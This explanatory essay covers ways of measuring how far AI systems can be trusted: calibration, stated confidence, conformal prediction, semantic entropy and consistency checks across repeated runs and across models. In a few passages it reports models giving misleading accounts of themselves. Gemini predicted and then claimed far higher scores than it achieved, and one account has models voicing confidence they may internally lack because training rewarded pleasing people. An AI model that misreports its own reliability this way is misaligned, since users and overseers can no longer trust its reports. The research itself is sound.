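Looking for bugs made the estimates more accurate but cost about twice as much per task. One patch, which failed, was supposed to add a missing identifier to a library catalogue's search results. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs found that a later step would leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

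For GPT-5.2 Codex, however, the bug hunt lowered estimates by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, so it did not help tell them apart. Kaddour and colleagues reduced the calibration error of the ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01 by fitting an S-shaped curve that converts each stated percentage into an actual success rate. But like the clinic's correction of a doctor's probabilities, this could not improve discrimination. The AUROC stayed at about 0.58, which means the corrected estimates barely distinguished good patches from bad ones. For the Gemini and Claude models, the bug hunt lowered estimates more on bad patches than on good ones, though again not significantly.

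Confidence could also fall during the work, and the fall was just as uninformative. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was 58% with a quarter of the steps done and 17% at three quarters, well below the actual success rate of 27%. The AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52 over the same period, as confidence fell more on successes (by 46 points) than on failures (by 38). Barkan and colleagues saw the Sonnets' confidence rise instead, but the two studies used different tasks and models. Kaddour and colleagues also had another copy of the model judge the work from a record, whereas each Sonnet judged its own work as it went along.

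The newest models in these experiments appeared around the end of 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. A stronger model will fail at fewer of the same tasks, so it will be less overconfident if its estimates stay the same. It won't necessarily discriminate better. Barkan and colleagues found that more capable models often didn't, and Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models were better calibrated but not clearly better at discrimination. A company therefore has to measure calibration and discrimination again for each new model.

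### Side by side with people

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave people and chatbots the same tasks and asked both how confident they were in each answer. The chatbots were free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude available between late 2023 and early 2025. The table shows discrimination as AUROC, calculated from each group's pooled answers.

| Task | People | Chatbots |
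|---|---|---|
| American football results | 0.52 | 0.55 to 0.60 |
| Oscar winners | 0.58 | 0.58 to 0.75 |
| Identifying quick sketches | 0.79 | 0.74 to 0.76 |
| General trivia | 0.50 | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| Facts about an unnamed university | 0.52 | 0.52 to 0.58 |

The task mattered more than whether a person or a chatbot did it. Pooling participants' confidence ratings probably puts people at a disadvantage, because one person's 70% may mean the same as another's 90%, while repeated runs of one chatbot are more alike. When Cash and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for each participant and averaged the results, people scored 0.62 on football, about the same as the chatbots. On trivia, people still did worse than three of the four chatbots.

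In the Oscars task, Gemini's expected score averaged 6.13 out of nine categories, and its actual score also averaged 6.13. But its AUROC was only 0.58, with a margin of error that included 0.5, so its confidence may have been no better than chance at separating right predictions from wrong ones.

People and chatbots also estimated their total scores before and after some tasks. On the sketch task, people's estimates were off by an average of 2.95 out of 20 beforehand and 2.36 afterwards, while ChatGPT's error grew from 1.47 to 3.67. Gemini identified fewer than one of the 20 sketches on average, but it had predicted that it would get ten and afterwards estimated that it had got more than 14. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a summary of the research, reports that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations. That was not true of the trivia task,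 where both Claude models' estimates improved afterwards and people's did not.

People are overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, and Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. Across six sets of questions, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test and underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension. The logic result covers 86 of 230 puzzles because the researchers kept only those that every model answered in a usable form.

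To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, one study asked models to guess when a person of a given sex and current age would die, and to state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probabilities came from US life tables. The models' average confidence that their guess was within one year was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

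Michael and colleagues explain this pattern as they would in people, by proposing that confidence follows difficulty only loosely. The correlation between confidence and the true probability was 0.94 in the reasoning models and 0.48 in the others, a much larger advantage for reasoning than Barkan and colleagues found. The difficulty of the lifespan question is clear from its wording, though, whereas a programming task can look easy but contain a trap. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* found three earlier models less sensitive to difficulty than people are.

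Token probabilities can also track accuracy in specialist work. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, experts and models chose between two abstracts, and both were more often right when they were more confident. The researchers measured each model's confidence by how much more predictable one abstract was to the model than the other, not by asking it for a percentage.

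Stated confidence was far less useful on a Chinese nursing examination. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure* reports that Gemini 2.0 Pro got 32 of 237 questions wrong and stated high confidence in 30 of those answers. It stated low confidence in three answers overall, so rechecking only those would have found two of the 32 errors.

### Why training rewards confident guesses

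Language models are better calibrated early in training than at the end. In the first stage, a model learns to predict a huge collection of text, and its penalty for a text it gives probability p is −log p. If it gives too much probability, in total, to the texts it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down by a common factor would reduce the average penalty, so training tends to remove the excess. OpenAI charts reprinted by Kalai and colleagues show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions at this stage and less so after reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and is trained to favor those that score well.

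A model that is well calibrated after the first stage of training still makes false statements. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but later training does little to reward that answer.

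Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model with a 10% chance of being right gains by guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests; nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers who train models to do well on such tests will therefore get models that guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, and models trained on those ratings learn to sound sure.

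As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90% the penalty is nine points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right gains 0.6 points on average under ordinary scoring and loses 3 under this rule. Announcing the penalty may not be enough by itself, however. Barkan and colleagues warned models that failure would be costly, and the models overestimated their chances anyway.

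Developers can also train the stated percentage directly. Suppose a model states confidence c and loses (c − 1)² points if it is right and c² if it is wrong. If its real chance of being right is 60%, it loses 0.24 points on average by stating 60% and 0.40 by stating 100%. Stating 60% gives the smallest average loss. The penalty also rewards discrimination. In the earlier table, the model that always gives 60% loses an average of 0.24 points per task, while the equally calibrated model that gives 80% or 40% loses 0.20.

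Damani and colleagues (2025) added a calibration reward to reinforcement learning and reported better calibration with no loss of accuracy. The reward trains a model to match its confidence to its success on the training questions, so a company that uses the model on its invoices still has to compare the stated percentages with the outcomes on those invoices.

### Does the model have access to its own states?

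The percentage a model gives as its confidence could be an outsider's estimate. A model can learn from its training text that people find tax law hard and addition easy, then give a lower figure for tax law without detecting anything about its own processing. Cash and colleagues similarly distinguish between cues people get from the task itself and cues they get from the experience of doing it, such as how easily an answer came to mind. They think chatbots almost certainly have only the first kind.

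*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* gives some reason to suspect that models estimate their own reliability as an outsider would. When the researchers told models to answer as an expert or a layman, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age, stated confidence shifted in line with stereotypes while accuracy stayed the same. If a model based its stated confidence only on how it had reached its answer, the role should have made little difference.

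A direct test compares a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. Binder and colleagues (cited by Barkan and colleagues) trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same examples. The first model did better on simple tasks, which suggests that it used information about itself that the examples did not contain. It did not do better on more complex tasks.

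Kaddour and colleagues made this kind of comparison on 25 tasks. On patches by the GPT model, the GPT and Gemini reviewers both had an AUROC of 0.55, so the GPT reviewer had no advantage in judging its own model's work. On patches by the Gemini model, the Gemini reviewer scored 0.57 and the GPT reviewer 0.39. These figures mean little with so few tasks. The reviewer was also a fresh copy without the activations of the copy that wrote the patch, so it had no internal record of the work.

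Other experiments change a model's internal states and check whether its reports change too. Jack Lindsey inserted the activation pattern for a particular concept into a model as it ran, then asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Kaddour and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models have limited but functional awareness of their internal states. However, a model may be able to detect a pattern that a researcher has planted without being able to detect that it has misread a date.

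The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* describes two possible reasons why a model states a falsehood with confidence. The model may not represent internally that the answer is doubtful, or it may represent the doubt but answer confidently anyway because training rewarded pleasing people. If the doubt is represented, a predictor trained on the model's activations could recover it even when the model's stated percentage leaves it out, but otherwise there may be nothing to recover.

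A network could not detect all its errors even with full access to its own internal states. For example, a network that learned to approve any invoice without a rejection stamp would process a forged, unstamped invoice just as it processes a genuine one. If the activations are the same in both cases, any confidence score computed from them will also be the same.

### Turning any score into a guarantee

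Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, uses a network's confidence figures without assuming that they are calibrated. It produces a list of possible answers rather than one answer with a percentage, and the list contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time.

Suppose the network assigns each invoice to one of 20 accounts, such as repairs or travel, and gives a probability for each account. The company takes 999 past invoices that the network did not train on and whose correct accounts it knows. For each, it computes a score, 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct account, so that a high score means the network did badly. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and finds the one in position

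k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

where n is the number of invoices and α the share of misses it will accept. With n at 999 and α at 5%, k is 950. If the 950th score is 0.93, the list for a new invoice will include every account with a probability of at least 7%.

If an invoice has probabilities of 60% for repairs, 25% for equipment, 9% for supplies and less than 7% for everything else, the list contains the first three accounts. If travel has a probability of 97%, the list contains only travel.

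If the new invoice comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The list includes the correct account exactly when the score falls in the first 950 places, which has a 95% chance (or slightly more if there are ties). This guarantee does not depend on how the network works or whether its probabilities are accurate, though better scores make the lists shorter. If random numbers replaced the probabilities, the lists would still include the correct account 95% of the time, but they would contain 19 of the 20 accounts on average.

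The 95% is an average over the possible choices of the 999 invoices, and for any particular 999 the true rate will usually lie between about 93.6% and 96.3%. It is also an average over easy and hard cases. Suppose that, out of 1,000 new invoices, 200 get lists of several accounts that always include the right one. The other 800 get a single account, so they are the ones a company would be most tempted to process without a clerk. All 50 misses then fall among those 800, where the error rate is over 6%.

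The overall rate can also be 95% when the correct account is never on the list for the supplier with the odd layout. If that supplier sends 1% of invoices, the rate for everyone else only has to be about 96%. The company can fix this by computing a separate threshold for that supplier, but only if it suspects that the supplier is different. A 95% guarantee takes at least 19 of the supplier's past invoices.

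When conditions change, a new invoice is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the guarantee no longer holds. If the same supplier's share of invoices grows to 10% and the company keeps the old threshold, the lists will be right only 86% of the time. The drop may not be visible in the lists. The company can detect it by having a clerk find the correct account for each invoice in a random sample of recent ones, and can then use that sample to set a new threshold.

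## What does a system's agreement with itself show?

Unlike conformal prediction, which needs past cases with known answers, a consistency check only compares a system's answers with one another. The simplest version is to repeat a question word for word. A tester can also reword it, or ask several questions whose answers are logically linked. If a network gives a 70% chance that a supplier will go bankrupt this year and a 50% chance that it won't, the two figures add up to 120%, so at least one is wrong. The tester can tell this before knowing whether the supplier goes bankrupt.

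Asking a system the same question repeatedly reveals only random errors, while rewording the question also reveals systematic errors that depend on the phrasing. If an error survives both checks, asking logically linked questions can still expose it by producing contradictory answers, unless the system makes a matching error in the linked answer.

Agreement is weaker evidence than conflict. By Bayes' rule, agreement multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the ratio of the chance of such agreement if the answer is right to the chance if it is wrong. Suppose the odds start at 3 to 1, and five repeated runs all agree for 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Agreement then raises the odds to 12 to 1. If wrong answers recur as often as right ones, the ratio is 1 and agreement leaves the odds unchanged. The tester can't work out the ratio from the repeated answers unless she also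 has some cases with known answers or some understanding of how the system errs.

### Counting meanings instead of wordings

Agreement is easy to count when a network can only approve or reject an invoice, but harder to count when a language model answers in sentences, because different sentences can mean the same thing. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed a way to measure how much the meaning of a model's answers varies. They wanted to catch what they call confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick words. For example, when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model may name the right variant of a protein on one run and a different variant on the next.

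The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a second language model judges whether they do. "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall into one group.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, SE = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each group. A tester who can't see the model's token probabilities can use the share of answers in each group instead.

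Suppose a model reads the due date on an invoice ten times. Six answers mean 4 May, three mean 5 April and one means 14 May. With natural logarithms, the semantic entropy is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1), or about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten meant the same date and 2.30 if all ten differed. The company could send every invoice with an entropy above some threshold to a clerk.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy computed over wordings and a predictor trained on the models' activations both reached 0.69. The predictor did worse when new questions came from a different source than its training questions. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no such training. The models were small by today's standards, so the AUROC may well differ for current ones.

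Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people with little coverage online and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Claims whose answers varied in meaning were more often false. This method worked better than asking GPT-4 directly whether a claim was true.

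The grouping can go wrong. When some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998, the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation. A more basic limit is that semantic entropy is 0 for a model that learned a common misconception and repeats it every time. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help with systematic errors.

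### A hundred questions

Suppose a company asks a model 100 questions. On 70 of them the model is right 95% of the time. On ten it gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time. On the remaining 20 it is right 40% of the time, and its errors are so scattered that the same wrong answer hardly ever comes up twice. If the runs are independent, the company can expect these results:

| Rule | Answers accepted | Of these, right | Accuracy |
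|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer from one run | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| Accept if all five runs agree | 62 | 54 | 87.5% |
| Accept if at least four of five agree | 80 | 70 | 87.8% |
| Accept if all 20 runs agree | 29 | 25 | 87.5% |

Requiring five identical answers eliminates nearly all the model's answers to the 20 uncertain questions, since the model gets one of those right five times in a row only about 1% of the time. But the rule accepts 77% of the ten misconceptions, the same share as for the 70 questions the model usually answers correctly. That leaves seven right answers for every wrong one, and more runs shrink both groups by the same proportion. With 20 runs, the company rejects more than half the right answers it accepted with five, and accuracy doesn't change.

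Extra runs help more when the most common answer is always accepted and none are rejected. With five runs, about 84 answers out of 100 are right. With many runs, the number rises to 90, because a right answer that comes up only 40% of the time is still more common than any one of the scattered errors. The remaining ten are again the misconceptions, which more runs don't correct.

Almost all the errors that remain under the unanimity rule are systematic, and because the system repeats them every time, the company can't tell from the answers how many there are. If the system had 30 misconceptions instead of ten, and knew the answers to 50 questions instead of 70, the company would still accept 62 answers, but nearly 40% of them would be wrong. To tell these two situations apart, someone has to check a sample of the unanimous answers against an outside source.

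### A model that runs on a phone

A recent audit shows how much repeating questions can help in judging a model's answers when its stated confidence is useless. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested the small language model that Apple lets app developers run on its devices. The model's stated confidence on factual questions averaged nearly 99%, but those figures were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.47). A classifier given 15 features visible to users, such as length and hedging words, barely distinguished confident errors from confident correct answers (AUROC 0.55).

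Pandey and colleagues then had the model answer each question five times and withheld the answer when the runs disagreed by more than a threshold set on separate questions. One test used 76 questions built on a false premise, such as asking for a property of something that doesn't exist. The model had confidently made up answers to 57 of them, and withholding inconsistent answers cut that to two. No fact constrains an invented answer, so it probably tends to change from run to run.

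On 103 ordinary factual questions, the model first gave 44 right answers and 59 wrong ones. The check removed 20 of the right answers and 54 of the wrong ones. This raised accuracy among the answers given from 42.7% to 82.8%, but the model now answered only 28.2% of the questions.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens to the unanswered questions. If a clerk can deal with them, the company gains a lot. If a user needs an answer on the spot, a system that gives no answer seven times out of ten may be of little use. Five runs also take up to five times as much computing, which drains a phone's battery. Pandey and colleagues suggest reserving the check for questions where a mistake would be serious. They audited one model on small sets of questions, so the size of the gain may differ elsewhere.

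### How much of the error is random?

Repetition is worth paying for only if a good part of a model's error is random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, measured this part with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the systematic part of a model's error, the distance between its average answer and the right one. Variance is the random part, the spread of its answers around that average. Suppose a model writes a program many times, and each version scores 1 if it passes a certain test and 0 if it fails. If 80% pass, the average squared error is 0.2. The average score is 0.8, which is 0.2 short of perfect, so bias² is 0.04 and variance is the other 0.16, or 80% of the error. If no version passes, the error is 1 and entirely systematic.

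Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models available in the summer of 2025 on science questions, general knowledge and programming, taking at least 30 samples per question in most tests. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its error. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain part of this. But among answers to the same question, those with more reasoning than usual also had a larger random share of error than those with less, at about the same accuracy.

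The errors that remained in larger models were not consistently more systematic or more random. In one model family, the random share of error on easy questions fell as the models got larger. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also averaged up to 32 answers to the same question from OpenAI's o4-mini. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias did not change. If 60% of a model's error is random, averaging four answers removes 45% of the total error, averaging 32 removes 58%, and no number of answers removes more than 60%.

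These results suggest that repetition should catch a larger share of errors on long tasks than on short ones. However, repetition is also hardest to use on long tasks. A company can ask a model the same question five times and keep the most common answer, but it can't do the same when the model is deleting files. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may be impractical when actions are irreversible.

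### The same task five times

A tester can compare more than final answers when the system is an agent. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task on two benchmarks, using 165 assistant tasks from GAIA and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had no known errors in their answer keys. They calculated twelve measures of whether repeated runs match, whether performance holds up under small changes, whether confidence predicts success, and how much harm failures do.

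Their consistency formula is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. With five runs, a task scores 1 if every run succeeds, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. The formula treats success and failure alike, so a task with one success also scores 0.36, and a task that always fails scores 1. Using only five runs also slightly overstates an erratic agent's consistency. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but it will average 0.2 because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all have the same result by chance.

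Outcome consistency was low across all 15 models. Agents often failed on one run at tasks they had completed on another, and the newest models were not reliably more consistent on both benchmarks. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Some models were more consistent on harder tasks than on easier ones, probably because they failed the hard ones every time.

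A company therefore has to consider the consistency score alongside the success rate. Suppose two agents each complete 60% of tasks. One always completes the same 60%, and the other has a 60% chance on every task. The company can limit the first agent to the tasks it has shown it can do. The second agent could fail any task, but a second attempt will often succeed, provided someone can recognise the failure and it did no damage.

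Rabanser and colleagues gave agents five paraphrases of each instruction, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". Most agents coped well with technical faults such as a tool that timed out, but several lost accuracy when only the wording changed. The drops were larger on GAIA, where a slightly different reading can lead an agent to run a different web search, than on τ-bench, where agents have fewer possible actions.

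The score was accuracy on the paraphrases divided by accuracy on the original wording. This measures whether average accuracy holds up, but it can miss contradictions between individual answers. An agent that fails 20 tasks in the original wording and 20 different tasks in the new wording gets a perfect score, even though its result changed on 40 tasks. A user deciding whether to trust a particular result would want those changes counted.

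### Checking a chess champion

Logically linked questions are most useful when a system is better than any available judge. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) start from the rule that if a relation P between inputs requires a relation Q between the right answers, a model whose answers break Q has made at least one mistake. The tester needs to know P and Q but none of the right answers. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, whatever the team's real prospects.

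One test of self-agreement used Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. Leela rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. On a board without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the position does not change who should win. In 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, or about 180, doing so changed Leela's rating by more than 0.5. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but after that move it gave Black no chance.

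Fluri and colleagues set up the chess engine Leela to always give the same position the same rating, so the errors they found were all systematic, and repeating a position would not have revealed them. They found the errors by comparing Leela's ratings of a position before and after rotating the board, which didn't require a player stronger than Leela.

The number of contradictions found depends on how the tester searches for them. A search that generated new positions from those with the largest contradictions found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling. This method is good for finding faults, but it can't estimate how often Leela errs in ordinary games because it was designed to collect unusual positions. Letting Leela search eight times as many continuations before rating a position reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

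The same approach could have revealed that the invoice network relied on rejection stamps. If the company had digitally removed the stamps from the archived scans, the network would have approved invoices it had just rejected. The company could have run this test without knowing which decisions were right, but someone would have had to suspect the stamps first, whereas in chess the rules determine which changes shouldn't matter.

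### Probabilities that don't add up

Forecasts also have no known right answers, at least until the event. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for forecasts and checked them against four consistency rules. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1. Rewording a question should leave the forecast unchanged. Forecasts of a sports record in successive years should never get worse. The probabilities of two events A and B should obey Bayes' rule, P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A). The table shows how often the models broke each rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

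| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Event and negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The researchers also asked each question four times in identical words to see whether the contradictions between rewordings were just random. Random variation accounted for less than 20% of the large contradictions. Most of the disagreement came from the wording itself, and a tester who only repeated the questions would have missed it.

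Fluri and colleagues also tried to make the models more consistent by telling them to work out the opposite question first and answer both together. The rate of large contradictions between GPT-4's answers about an event and its negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But the rate between rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and results on the Bayes' rule check did not improve. Fluri and colleagues regard such instructions as a simple stand-in for training. If training works the same way, developers who train a model to pass one check may learn little about its consistency on others when it passes.

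*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures a contradiction by how much a trader could gain from it. In the supplier example, the network gives a 70% chance of bankruptcy and a 50% chance of no bankruptcy, so it has in effect given two forecasts of bankruptcy, 70% and 50%. The paper's formula takes the geometric mean of their odds, which gives a compromise of about 60%. Using this compromise for both questions earns a slightly better total score under a logarithmic scoring rule, whether or not the supplier goes bankrupt. The compromise can still be far from the truth.

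*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) extends this from pairs of forecasts to whole sets. A Dutch book is a collection of bets that makes a profit whatever happens, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when a set of probabilities contradicts itself. In one case, a model gave a 40% chance that a share's return the next day would fall in one range, 38.33% for the neighbouring range, and 81.67% for the two combined, although the separate figures add up to only 78.33%. A trader who bets on each range separately and against the combination gains about 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever the share does.

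Andrews and Sarkar had 15 models forecast returns for 100 combinations of a share and a date. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the most consistent model to 20 cents for the least. The models differed much less in accuracy, but ranking them by consistency and by accuracy gave similar orders, with a correlation of 0.91. Someone could have used consistency to choose reasonably between these models before any outcome was known.

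That correlation comes from 15 models answering one kind of question, and logic doesn't guarantee it. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. They also found that consistency depends heavily on how the tester asks the question. Adding a relevant news headline made the forecasts contradict one another more, and adding irrelevant details could multiply the contradictions by ten.

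Measured consistency also depends on how a tester extracts the probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that one open-weight model's probabilities for an event and its negation had a sum that differed from 1 by 0.29 when read from its token probabilities and by 0.12 when the model stated them. More sampling doesn't necessarily reduce the inconsistency. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026), raising the number of samples from eight to 32 left the inconsistency between an event and its negation at about 0.14 for a panel of three models.

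### What current models still get wrong

The strongest models now pass the simplest of these tests. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and found that their probabilities nearly always added up to 1 where they should. He therefore used a harder test based on the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

Suppose a model estimates from a supplier's record that there is an 80% chance the supplier is careful. It also estimates that the next invoice has a 5% chance of containing an error if the supplier is careful, and a 40% chance if the supplier is careless. Together these figures imply a 12% chance of an error in the next invoice. If the model gives 20% when asked for that chance directly, its estimates are inconsistent. Potash asked for each figure in a separate conversation, so that the model could not adjust one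 answer to fit another.

GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points from those its other answers implied, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 1.9. The other models had larger gaps. To find out which gaps were random, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings and estimated the gap that remained after allowing for variation between wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap at first, but GLM's mostly averaged out over the rewordings while Gemini's did not. Averaging several answers should therefore help a user of GLM more than a user of Gemini.

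Potash had built the questions so that he could compute the right answers, which let him test whether contradictions point to errors. In all seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors. The direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap was large as when it was small. This is partly arithmetic, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The contradiction doesn't show which estimate is wrong. For Gemini it was more often the direct answer, and for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro it was more often the one built from parts.

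Even when a model's two estimates nearly matched, its direct answer was off by an average of 0.21 to 0.41 in log-odds, depending on the model. For a probability near 50%, that is about five to ten percentage points. The comparison between models uses only 95 items, so the differences between them are rough estimates.

### Experts who contradict themselves

People also give different answers to the same question. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman writes that experienced radiologists who judge chest X-rays as normal or abnormal contradict themselves 20% of the time when they see the same image again. Each contradiction means one of the two readings is wrong, so at least 10% of the readings are wrong. The error rate could be much higher, since two matching readings can both be wrong.

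Kahneman and three colleagues give two more examples in a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article on inconsistent decisions. When pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsy results twice, the correlation between their ratings was 0.61. When software developers estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take, their estimates differed by 71% on average. By this measure, some experts are less consistent than many neural networks, which can return exactly the same output every time if their makers remove all the randomness.

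People seem to use their own consistency as a guide to whether they are right. Asher Koriat proposed in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (2012) that someone choosing between two answers draws a handful of considerations from memory, and feels more confident the more of them favour the same answer. This resembles running a network several times and counting how often the runs agree.

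The model predicts when confidence will mislead. People who share the same experience draw on similar considerations, so they tend to reach the same answer and should be most confident when they give the popular one. Koriat found this pattern. Confidence was a good guide on most questions, where the popular answer was right, but when most people were wrong, those who gave the popular answer were more confident than those who gave the right one. For example, someone asked for the capital of Australia may think of the opera house, the harbour and the Olympic Games, which all suggest Sydney.

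The ten misconceptions in the example of 100 questions would mislead a person in the same way. Her considerations agree because they share a source, as the network's runs share their training, and asking again would not reveal this in either case.

### Running again and checking another way

Testers can repeat a question to a network more easily than to a person. Running a network normally leaves its parameters unchanged, so a tester can start every run from an identical state, with no memory of the earlier ones. A radiologist may recognise an X-ray she saw last week and repeat her earlier judgement, which would make her look more consistent than she is. Researchers can hide the repeats among other images or wait a few months, but they can't return her to her earlier state, and she may have learned something or be more tired by the second reading.

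Every run of the network starts from the same state, including anything it learned wrongly, which also limits what repetition can show. A bookkeeper who doubts a total can add the column from the bottom up, compare it with the bank statement or phone the supplier. Each check differs from her first calculation, so it is less likely to repeat a mistake she made there. She may misread a faint 7 as a 1 every time she looks at it, but the bank statement will show the amount that was paid.

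A language model with access to tools can check some of its own work. It can add the invoice lines directly, then write a short program that adds them again. If the totals match, an addition error is unlikely. But if the model misread a 7 before doing either, the program will correctly add the wrong figures and give the same wrong total.

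## What does agreement between different systems add?

A network from a different developer, trained on different examples, might read the faint 7 correctly. The two totals would then differ, and a clerk could recheck the invoice. The more often both networks fail on the same invoice, the less the second one helps.

### What independence is worth

Consider two networks that approve or reject invoices, each wrong on 10% of them. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10% of 10%, or 1%. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means independent and 1 means that the networks always err together, both are wrong on a share

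e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

where e is each network's error rate. At a correlation of 0.5 this comes to 5.5%. When one network errs, the other then errs too 55% of the time, instead of 10%.

| Out of 10,000 invoices | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 8,100 | 8,550 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 550 |
| Networks disagree | 1,800 | 900 |
| Error rate among agreed answers | 1.2% | 6.0% |
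| Share of one network's errors that the other exposes | 90% | 45% |

When the correlated networks agree, they are wrong five times as often. They still look better, because they agree more often and leave the clerk fewer invoices to settle.

Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more than two possible answers, because two systems that are both wrong can then give different answers. If two independent networks sort invoices into 20 accounts and pick at random among the 19 wrong ones when they err, fewer than one in 1,000 of the answers they agree on is wrong. The advantage shrinks if both networks tend to make the same mistakes.

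### Accuracy without an answer key

With three networks, the company can estimate how accurate each one is without knowing the right answer to a single invoice. It has to assume that their errors are independent, that each network is equally likely to err on good and bad invoices, and that each does better than chance. Two networks with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their agreement rate g₁₂ is therefore a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), which can be rearranged as

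2g₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

One pair is not enough. Agreement on 82% of invoices fits two networks that are 90% accurate, but also a perfect network and one that is 82% accurate. Three networks form three pairs, which is enough to solve for all three accuracies:

(2a₁ − 1)² = (2g₁₂ − 1)(2g₁₃ − 1) / (2g₂₃ − 1)

If every pair agrees 82% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.64, so 2a₁ − 1 is 0.8 and each network is 90% accurate. Three networks that were each right only 10% of the time would agree just as often, so the company has to assume that its networks beat chance. The calculation also works when the networks differ in accuracy. For example, agreement rates of 86%, 77% and 74% imply accuracies of 95%, 90% and 80%.

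If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, networks that are 90% accurate agree on 91% of invoices, and the formula estimates their accuracy at about 95%. The company would then estimate an error rate about half the true one, and it could not detect the mistake from the three agreement rates.

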